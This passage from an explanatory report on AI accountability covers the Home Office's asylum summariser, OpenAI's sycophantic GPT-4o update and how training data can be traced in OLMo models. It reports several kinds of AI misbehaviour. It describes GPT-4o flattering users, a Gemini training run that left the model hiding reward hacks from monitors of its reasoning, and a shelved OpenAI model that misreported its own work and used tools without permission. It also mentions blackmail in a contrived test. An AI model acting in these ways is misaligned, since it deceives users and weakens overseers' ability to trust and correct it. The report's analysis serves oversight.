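The sample is too small for other purposes, such as finding out whether the tool handles a particular language badly. A language spoken by 2% of claimants would appear in only about four of the 203 summaries. Checking one summary in 300 also does almost nothing to protect the people in the other 299 cases. If 15% of 55,000 summaries were bad enough to fail, nearly all of those 8,000 or so would have reached a caseworker without an expert's check.

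Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, but only seven reports arrived in four months. As Illingworth notes, voluntary channels like this always undercount problems.

The policy search tool now gets even less scrutiny. In April, ministers said experts were still testing it. In August, Anna Turley, who had replaced Norris as minister, confirmed that the testing had ended, Electronic Immigration Network reports.

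### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

The Home Office's main defence is that the summaries do not decide claims. According to Norris, the tool is only an aid, and caseworkers must read all the evidence before making a decision. The ministry's quality checks include whether caseworkers have considered every document. In the pilot, none of the caseworkers interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions.

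At the end of September 2025, 62,171 asylum cases were waiting for an initial decision. Saving 23 minutes on each would free about 24,000 hours of work. Faster decisions would help claimants who have been waiting for months. Tired caseworkers can also overlook facts when they read long transcripts without AI.

Human decisions are often wrong too. Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* cites a calculation by the charity Refugee Council that 36% of decided appeals succeed, or 66% counting cases where the Home Office reconsidered. People who appeal are not a random selection of claimants, so these are not error rates for all decisions. Still, they are a reason to compare the tool with caseworkers' actual performance, which was far from perfect before it arrived.

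The legal opinion argues that caseworkers are unlikely to save so much time if they have to check the whole transcript in every case. It suggests that they probably rely on the summaries to a material extent.

This argument is serious but slightly overstated. An overview can make a long document quicker to read, as an abstract does for a scientific paper. The Home Office also designed the tool partly to refresh caseworkers' memories of cases they already knew, and a caseworker who has seen a transcript before may need less time to find the important parts.

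However, the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts. Caseworkers may have spent a third less time on the evidence because they skimmed the parts that the summary made seem unimportant. The pilot can't show whether they did. Software that recorded which pages each caseworker opened, and for how long, would help, although caseworkers may not read every page they open.

The time saving hasn't yet produced faster decisions overall. Open Rights Group calculated that average monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staff shortages or a change in the mix of cases could explain this, so these figures aren't evidence that the tool slows people down. But ministers need better evidence than a small pilot to claim that the tool makes the system more efficient.

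### What experiments show about human review

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, even when better information is available. It can lead someone to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because it isn't in the output. The second error is the greater danger when a summary leaves something out.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some also had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed attention. They knew that the instruments were always right but the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, while students without it missed the same events 3% of the time.

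Having the correct information in front of the students was therefore not enough. They seem to have looked less carefully because they expected the aid to tell them what mattered. A caseworker with a complete transcript and an incomplete summary is in a similar position.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was right, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct one about 80% of the time, and very experienced ones did only slightly better. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the inexperienced group and about 45% for the very experienced group.

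These results are worrying for the Home Office because its caseworkers rarely stay long enough to become very experienced. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), examined recruitment, training and quality checks in the second half of 2025. According to Electronic Immigration Network, the inspectors found that 882 decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%. Those who left had typically been in the job for about 11 months. The inspectors also found that training was compressed, quality assurance was limited and managers focused on productivity.

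Neither experiment used text from an LLM. The closest evidence is the study of AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught at most a third of the planted errors. As a rough illustration, if 15% of asylum summaries have a serious fault and caseworkers do no better than the physicians, at least 10% of decisions would still be at risk. Caseworkers must read the whole transcript, which should help them, but they also have far more text to check than the physicians did.

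Human review can work under better conditions, as it did in the pilot trial where clinicians edited AI drafts of discharge summaries and referrals, but those clinicians knew their subject well.

The Home Office's evidence on over-reliance came from interviews. People are poor judges of whether a summary has influenced them, because they don't know what they would have decided without it. A caseworker who never learned of the second arrest would sincerely report that the summary had no effect.

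An experiment with planted errors would answer the question directly. The Home Office could take old transcripts in which experts have agreed on the key facts, and give caseworkers an accurate summary, a summary with one key fact removed, or no summary. It would then check whether their draft decisions dealt with that fact. If 90% did so without a summary and 70% with the faulty one, about 60 decisions in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The experiment would cost far less than comparing 4,700 real decisions in each group, and would put no claimant at risk.

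The same method could test improvements. Source references would let caseworkers check a doubtful statement quickly, but wouldn't help them notice what the summary omits. Requiring caseworkers to write down the key facts before they see the summary might help them catch more omissions, although it would take up some of the time the summaries save.

### The moral crumple zone

If a caseworker misses a fact because the summary left it out, then under the written rules the caseworker is at fault for not reading the transcript properly. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this kind of arrangement in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person operating an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation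 behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators received much of the blame, but a light on their control panel had misled them. It showed that the system had sent a command to close a valve, but the valve was still open. The operators made mistakes, but the panel's designers had made those mistakes much more likely.

A caseworker similarly has little control over the summariser. Other people chose GPT-4o, wrote the prompt, left out source references, decided that a summary couldn't fail on relevance, and set the sample size. Managers also decide how many cases each caseworker should finish. These choices all affect how likely the caseworker is to miss a fact, but none appears in the record of an individual decision.

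The quality checks could make this worse. A reviewer checking whether the caseworker considered all the documents will record a missed fact as a failure to consider one of them. Unless the reviewer also compares the summary with the transcript, nobody will discover that the summary contributed to the mistake. This further weakens the pilot's finding that no faulty decision was related to the tool. Illingworth reports that the mandatory monthly check still doesn't cover the summaries.

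The comparison with a crumple zone has limits. A claimant who challenges a decision in court brings the case against the Home Secretary, so the caseworker isn't personally liable. It is also reasonable to expect someone with this much power over another person's life to read the evidence. Managers treat caseworkers unfairly when they rely on that duty as their main safeguard but make it harder to perform, by giving caseworkers too little time or a summary they can't easily check. Ontario's minister defended AI note-takers in much the same way.

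Better records would allow investigators to assign responsibility more accurately. The Home Office could store each summary with the caseworker's corrections and the versions of the model and prompt that produced it. If 40 caseworkers missed the same kind of fact, and every summary had omitted it, the prompt would be a much more likely cause than 40 separate lapses. The legal opinion calls for an audit trail of each step in a decision, and for technical measures that make caseworkers open the source material.

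### Claimants can't correct the summary

A claimant who was arrested is the person best able to notice that a summary leaves out the arrest. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they can't see the summary. In *Asylum*, another written answer to Parliament, the Home Office says that it doesn't give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that the use of AI hasn't changed this. Turley confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell claimants that it has used AI on their claims.

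An AI tool can produce a faulty summary even from a perfect transcript, so correcting the transcript isn't enough. A lawyer might notice from a refusal letter that the caseworker overlooked something, but by then the claimant has to appeal. A lawyer who doesn't know that a summary existed also has no reason to ask for it.

Showing claimants the summary before the decision would be the most direct remedy. It would add work and delay, because many claimants would need a translation and some would dispute the emphasis of an accurate summary. The Home Office could limit the delay by setting a short deadline and asking only for factual errors and important omissions. It could also try this with a few hundred claimants first, which would also help check the failure rate the experts found.

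The legal opinion, which Open Rights Group published in March 2026, argues that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the tool, explain how it is used and show them the output. The opinion says that failing to tell them is likely to be unlawful, and that the Home Office probably also breaches data protection law if a summary contains inaccurate personal data and the claimant has no chance to correct it.

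Several of the opinion's other arguments depend on how the tool works in practice. Public authorities must make reasonable enquiries before they act, a duty known as the Tameside duty after a 1976 case. The opinion argues that this duty requires the Home Office to properly assess the tool's accuracy, bias and effect on decisions. It also warns that a decision could be unlawful if the caseworker relied on a summary that left out relevant evidence or contained a material error of fact. For people who fear torture, a process without adequate safeguards might breach the procedural duties under Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

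This is advice to a campaigning client, and a court could disagree. It also predates the full rollout and the sampling results. Those results strengthen the argument about accuracy, since the Home Office's own experts rejected more summaries than in the pilot. But they slightly help the Home Office's case on the duty to enquire, because they show that it kept checking.

### The evidence that remains secret

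Much of the evidence needed to settle these disputes exists but isn't public. The Home Office has refused to release the summariser's prompt. It says it completed equality assessments for both tools, but it hasn't published them. In April 2026, another Home Office minister could not confirm in a written answer, *Asylum* (Tapp, 2026), whether the ministry would publish its data protection assessments. The ministry has since disclosed them only in redacted form. Neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithmic tools.

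Open Rights Group also reports that the Home Office admitted it had not followed the principles in the government's AI Playbook, a guide for departments that use AI. In its explanation, the Home Office referred to the pilots, which had ended before the Playbook came out in February 2025. Both tools went into full use after the Playbook came out.

The Home Office refused a request for material about the evaluation of the pilots, and the requester complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) allowed the Home Office to withhold the material under exemptions for the formulation of government policy and for information received in confidence. The decision was issued on 8 June, six weeks after the summariser went into full use. It covers only the right to withhold the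 material, so it isn't evidence of the evaluation's quality.

Illingworth reports that the Home Office has also ruled out an independent audit for now because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". Frequent changes make an audit go out of date sooner, but they also make new errors more likely. Open Rights Group reported that by October 2026 the Home Office was already using the tools in every asylum decision.

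The Home Office could easily publish some of the missing evidence without revealing anything about any claimant. It could release the blank marking form, the number of summaries that scored badly on each criterion and an explanation of the 19 summaries unaccounted for. The relevance scores would be the most useful, because they would show how many of the 139 summaries that passed had left out an important fact.

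## A fine-tuning decision traced after release: OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployer such as the Home Office can change its own prompt but has no control over how the developer trains the model. Usually only the developer can trace a fault that comes from training. OpenAI publicly traced one such fault in spring 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users so much that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI published a brief account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The second describes the training, the tests and the decision to release.

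Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval at the expense of giving good answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that such a model may exploit quirks in the people who rate it, making its answers look better without being better. The updated GPT-4o flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The same fault in a summariser could tilt a summary towards what the doctor or caseworker already seems to believe. But OpenAI's accounts cover only ChatGPT, so they aren't evidence that the update affected tools built on GPT-4o, such as the Home Office's.

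### How reward signals shape a model

OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned from a large amount of text. It first fine-tunes this model on good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The score combines several reward signals. One might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. Users don't rate answers during the training itself, so a signal based on thumbs-up ratings typically comes from a second model, which has learned from past ratings to predict what users would think of a new answer. In the simplest arrangement, the developer gives each signal a weight and adds up the results:

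total = (weight 1 × signal 1) + (weight 2 × signal 2) + …

Here is an example with invented numbers. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan that has a serious flaw. A frank answer points out the flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan. The main signal, which covers correctness and helpfulness, gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs-up signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal is the only one, the frank answer wins easily. If the thumbs-up signal gets 40% of the weight, the totals are:

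- Frank: (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.64
- Flattering: (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.66

The training now rewards flattery, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher. This happens when the thumbs-up signal has more than 37.5% of the weight.

Training can turn a gap as small as 0.02 into a large change in behaviour. A common form of reinforcement learning limits how far the model can drift from its starting point. Full training of this kind multiplies the model's original odds of choosing one answer over the other by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between the two totals and β sets how strict the limit is. The table assumes that the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and that β is 0.02. These numbers are invented too.

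| Signals used in training | Frank answer's total | Flattering answer's total | Chance of a frank answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 | over 99.9% |
| Main 70%, thumbs-up 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 95% |
| Main 60%, thumbs-up 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 27% |
| Main signal only, plus a second change that adds 0.08 to the flattering answer | 0.80 | 0.58 | over 99.9% |
| Main 70%, thumbs-up 30%, plus the same second change | 0.68 | 0.70 | 27% |

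A team that tested the 30% thumbs-up signal and the second change separately would probably approve both, because only a test of the two together would reveal the problem.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It hasn't published the reward signals' weights or scores, so outsiders can't check this.

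### From the first tests to the withdrawal

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes in more detail how the company chose the update. Engineers built many versions, and the company kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. It then ran an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back every day.

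Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did a hands-on check of HH. One member said HH felt off because it did too much to prolong the conversation and validate the user.

The sources disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but says none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the New York Times that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss that very problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion did not reach the formal test results. In that case, OpenAI also needed a better way to get testers' concerns to whoever approved the release.

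The testers had doubts about HH, but its results in the offline tests and the A/B test were good. OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late March | Released GG, the previous version |
| 24–25 April | Released HH to all users |
| 27 April | Changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) late at night to reduce the flattery |
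| 28 April | Began returning users to GG, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Published its first account |
| 2 May | Published its second account |

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and complaints began immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

Going back to GG didn't fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, so a version live for only a few days can't account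 for all of them. GPT-5, which was less validating, replaced GPT-4o as the default in August.

### The missing test

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the problem was known. The company's Model Spec, its public guidelines for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

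The A/B test was a poor substitute because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward signal. It tracked thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. A model that has learned to please users will do well on these measures. Adding more users would have made the results more precise, but the test would not have detected flattery any better.

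A counterfactual test would have been more useful. A tester could submit the same business plan several times as the user's own and several times as a stranger's, then count the flaws the model mentions in each case. Similarly, buyers of summarisers could add a line to the prompt saying that the caseworker suspects the claimant of lying, and check whether the summary leaves out more of the facts that support the claim than it does without that line.

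Even a bad result might not have stopped the release. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model. This is worrying for a hospital or council, because hallucination is one of the faults it most needs the developer to catch.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. It would also give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early. It promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be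 subtle.

### How much OpenAI's account explains

Outside readers found the second account much better than the first. In a blog post, Willison (2025) criticised the first as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called the first account "paper thin".

In its second account, OpenAI is still cautious about the cause. It offers an "early assessment" and writes only that the changes "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked.

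If the thumbs-up signal was new in April, it can't explain why GG, the March version, was also sycophantic. However, OpenAI's first account describes thumbs-up ratings as a normal part of its model training, so GG may have had a weaker form of the same problem. Something else may also have contributed to the sycophancy in both versions.

Retraining the model without each of the changes in turn would be a stronger test of the cause. Testing every combination of the three changes that OpenAI names would take eight versions (2 × 2 × 2). This would be expensive with a full-sized model, but a smaller one might be enough to identify the main cause. OpenAI's accounts include no such comparison. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make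 a trait more common, and may lead to better methods. Tracing a particular flattering answer to particular training examples is a separate task that requires access to the training data.

OpenAI also doesn't name the person or office responsible in either of its accounts. In the second, it writes "we decided to launch the model". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they don't identify who approved the release, which may have been someone else.

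It would be useful for the public to know which office had the authority to release the model, what evidence it saw and whether the testers could have stopped the release. An investigator could then tell whether a manager had overruled a clear warning or had never received one. Companies can volunteer this information, or the law can require it. The public doesn't need the name of the engineer who set the weights, and publishing it could easily turn that engineer into the kind of crumple zone that Elish describes, taking the blame for a decision made by managers.

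### How xAI and Google explained their faults

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI attributed faulty outputs from its chatbot, Grok, mostly to instructions and software, not fine-tuning. In February, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee, formerly of OpenAI, who had made the change without asking anyone. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. In July, after Grok had praised Hitler, the company blamed an update to the software around the model. For 16 hours, the update had made Grok more likely to echo users' extremist posts.

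A faulty prompt is easier to trace than a faulty reward signal, because anyone with the old and new versions can see which words changed. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, which lets outsiders make some of these comparisons. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published in August, describes the company's training pipeline and includes further transparency commitments.

Calling a change "unauthorised" doesn't explain why someone could make it without approval. The February explanation came closest to identifying a person but is the least satisfying. If one employee could change the instructions for a product with millions of users, the people who designed the approval process share the blame.

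Google's explanation is more comparable to OpenAI's because it concerns training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

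The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of the training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

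Google's evidence about the cause is stronger than OpenAI's because it includes a comparison run. In that run, which was similar except that the scoring no longer covered the model's reasoning, the reasoning mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty had trained the model to stop mentioning them. However, the run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so Google had less to lose by admitting the mistake than OpenAI did by explaining a faulty release.

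Anthropic has also disclosed training faults. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, includes section headings about exposing a model's reasoning to grading pressure and training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

### Do poor test results now stop a release?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. It was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Saachi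 Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier described the model as "state-of-the-art" in several areas, including software engineering and science.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's practice has changed. In April 2025 it used deception tests mainly to track progress, and in September 2026 poor results on such tests helped stop the launch of a more capable model. Giving up a planned release in a very competitive market is more convincing than a written promise.

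The GPT-6.1 Astra case doesn't show that OpenAI would keep its most demanding promise, to block a model when testers had doubts even if the measurements looked good, because that model had failed the measurements. Commercial pressure to please users also continued after the GPT-4o episode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that users weren't connecting with the safer version of the chatbot. An attached memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

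The case also provides little evidence about errors in summaries. A model could be honest about its actions and careful about permission but still leave the warfarin out of Mrs Hale's summary. Hospitals and councils can't assume that a developer would hold back a model over such an omission.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision and for pausing work on other models over similar concerns. But he argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The GPT-4o update supports his argument, because OpenAI released the model despite a warning from its own testers. An outside body with the power to stop a release could also make mistakes, but it would have less to gain from a model that keeps users coming back.

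OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. A deployer considering it should ask for its scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, along with the pass marks and when OpenAI set them. If OpenAI had lowered the pass marks after September, the new model could have passed without being any safer.

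## Tracing a model's output to its training data: the open OLMo models

OpenAI explained its sycophantic update using training records that outsiders can't inspect. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes such records for its own family of models, OLMo. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Anyone can download the text these models learned from, the programs that filtered it, the fine-tuning examples, the training code and logs, and the checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data" in its launch post, also titled *Olmo 3*. Outsiders can largely trace the data, but they can't trace who chose it.

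Most models described as open only let people download the finished parameters. This is true of the Gemma and Llama models in Rickman's gender-swap test, so he could show that Gemma left out more of women's health problems but couldn't look for the cause in its training data. A few projects besides OLMo do publish their data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from the Swiss AI project, comes with its datasets and a checkpoint from each stage of fine-tuning.

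Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, describes its newest language models. They come with 1,707 checkpoints, but the largest has only 2.7 billion parameters and none has been fine-tuned for chat. A council that wanted an open summariser would more likely start with Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a chat model from December 2025. That model is well behind the best closed ones and might make more mistakes, though their causes would be easier to find.

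### Three documented choices

Olmo 3 was trained first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as maths and coding, and then on long documents, before being fine-tuned. Ettinger and colleagues describe hundreds of choices made during this process, often with the experiments behind them.

One was how to define good text. A small program gives every web page a quality score. The team trained it to recognise text resembling chatbot conversations and explanations from a Reddit forum, using 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text as the bad examples. They then sorted the pages into 24 topics with 20 quality bands each. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which the worst 40% of pages are dropped and the best 5% are used seven times. In their experiments, repeating the best pages worked better than keeping the top quarter once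 each. But the score measures how closely a page resembles a helpful answer on the internet, so hurried care notes full of abbreviations would probably score badly even if they were accurate.

The team also had to decide how much of each topic to include. They trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures, with about five models per category (about 120 for the 24 web topics). They measured how well each model predicted the right answers to benchmark questions, fitted equations linking the mixture to the results, and chose the mixture with the best predicted average. This mixture contained far more science, maths and software than the web does. In a test on models with a billion parameters, it improved the average result, but results on 13 of 54 tasks got worse. When the team gave more weight to benchmarks for maths, coding or question answering, the procedure favoured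 data for those skills. It would therefore protect a model's ability to summarise care records only if the benchmarks included a test of that ability.

The team's third choice concerned answer length in preference tuning, a kind of fine-tuning in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred answers were often much longer. In one part of the data, a fifth of them were at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected ones, which would have taught the model to write needlessly long answers. For chat, the team therefore kept only pairs that differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some benchmark scores at first, especially in maths, but the team nearly always preferred the model with shorter answers in informal tests, and that model did better after the next stage of training. A vendor building a summariser would need to check whether the limit also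 led the model to omit information.

Finding out who made these choices is much harder. The report credits 14 people with data curation infrastructure and experiments, 27 with data for the later stages, and five with technical leadership, and some names appear in several groups. It doesn't link anyone to the 100-token limit. Not every choice was based on an experiment, either. For example, the team capped prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, at 35% of the preference data, and gave this reason in a footnote: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too."

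### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's entire training data for exact matches with its output. The tool uses a prebuilt index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

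When the model produces an answer, OLMoTrace does the following:

1. It finds the longest sequences in the answer that occur word for word in the training data. For each position in the answer, it looks up all the text from there onwards. Even if the whole passage isn't in the index, one of the two entries next to where it would belong must share the longest opening with it, so a single search is enough. The tool drops sequences that run past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match.
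2. It keeps the most distinctive sequences, up to one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each sequence, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping sequences, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer, using a standard search-engine formula called BM25, and displays them beside the highlighted answer.

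In the second step, the tool measures how distinctive a phrase is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Suppose each word in "as well as the" makes up 2% of all text. The product is 0.02⁴, or 1.6 in 10 million. If "takes", "warfarin" and "daily" have frequencies of 1 in 5,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 20,000, the product for "takes warfarin daily" is 1 in 100 trillion. A lower product means a more distinctive phrase, so the tool would keep "takes warfarin daily" first, although it is shorter.

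For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the previous generation, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds, which is fast enough to use during a conversation. However, GPT-4o rated the top document as relevant in only 63.3% of conversations, and as off-topic, too general or too uninformative in the rest.

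### Why a match doesn't show the cause

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the output and may not be evidence that the output is true. A phrase may occur in thousands of documents, of which the tool shows ten, and the model might have produced the same words without any of them.

Exact matching also misses sources whose wording differs slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on computer code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method, where 100% means always ranking the true source first. It scored higher than the rival on seven-token snippets, which seldom contained a renamed variable.

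Summaries are especially hard to trace this way because most of their wording comes from the record in the prompt. If a summary states that Mrs Hale "walks with a frame", OLMoTrace might match the phrase to text from a shop that sells walking frames, but the model got it from her care note. A match is more useful for an invented phrase. If an AI note-taker writes "no masses" when nobody examined the patient, finding the phrase in many medical texts would at least suggest that the model learned it as a stock expression. OLMoTrace cannot help with omissions, such as the warfarin missing from Mrs Hale's summary.

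### Estimating which documents had an effect

The most direct way to find out whether a document affected an output is to train the model again without it. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about $2.75 million, so nobody can do this for every document. Influence functions, a method that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

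change in error on the answer if the document is removed ≈ (1/n) × g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Here n is the number of training documents, and each g is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on a text would change if each parameter increased slightly. H describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. A positive result means removing the document would make the answer less likely, so the document supported the answer.

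For example, a model might have two parameters, with an answer whose gradient is (1, −1) and a document whose gradient is (2, −1). If we ignore H and n, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 2 + 1 = 3, so the document supported the answer. A document with the gradient (−1, 1) gets −2, so it worked against the answer.

A real model has billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate H. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the error, which isn't strictly true of an LLM. And if 50 web pages contain the same stereotype, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so each will look harmless even if together they caused the fault.

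Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes a recent study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty. They estimated how much 5.68 million of about 1.26 billion documents had influenced Olmo 3's results on four benchmarks. Stories, personal writing and dialogue had an unusually strong influence on its results for questions about social situations. To check this, they made the model "unlearn" the literature they had estimated to be most influential. Its score on those questions fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category.

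This is good evidence that the estimates are informative about groups of documents, but weaker evidence that they are informative about single documents. The sample covered only about one document in 220, so it would probably have missed any particular page an auditor was looking for. Making a finished model unlearn something also differs from never training the model on it.

Fine-tuning data is easier to investigate because there is much less of it. The research company Goodfire studied why preference tuning had made Olmo more willing to answer harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs of answers in which the preferred one complied and the rejected one didn't, then tested changes to the data. Its method also found effects that testers would be unlikely to look for, including a greater willingness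 to write fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish.

Removing the suspicious examples doesn't always work. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviour in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. They found that the model had largely picked up both from the "teacher", the model that wrote its fine-tuning answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviour, but dropping the prompts did not. They still don't know which features of the data transmit the behaviour. An auditor who looks for a few bad examples may therefore find none, because the cause is spread across many answers that look fine.

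Influence estimates are most useful for suggesting which data to test. A much stronger test is to change that data, repeat the relevant stage of training and see whether the fault disappears.

### The records an auditor needs

Suppose a council uses a summariser built on Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, and a social worker notices that it tends to understate women's needs. An auditor would first compare the stored summaries with the records behind them, then confirm the gap with a counterfactual test. Next, they would replace the vendor's prompt with a plain one. If the gap disappeared, the vendor's prompt would be the likely cause, and the auditor would not need to examine the training data.

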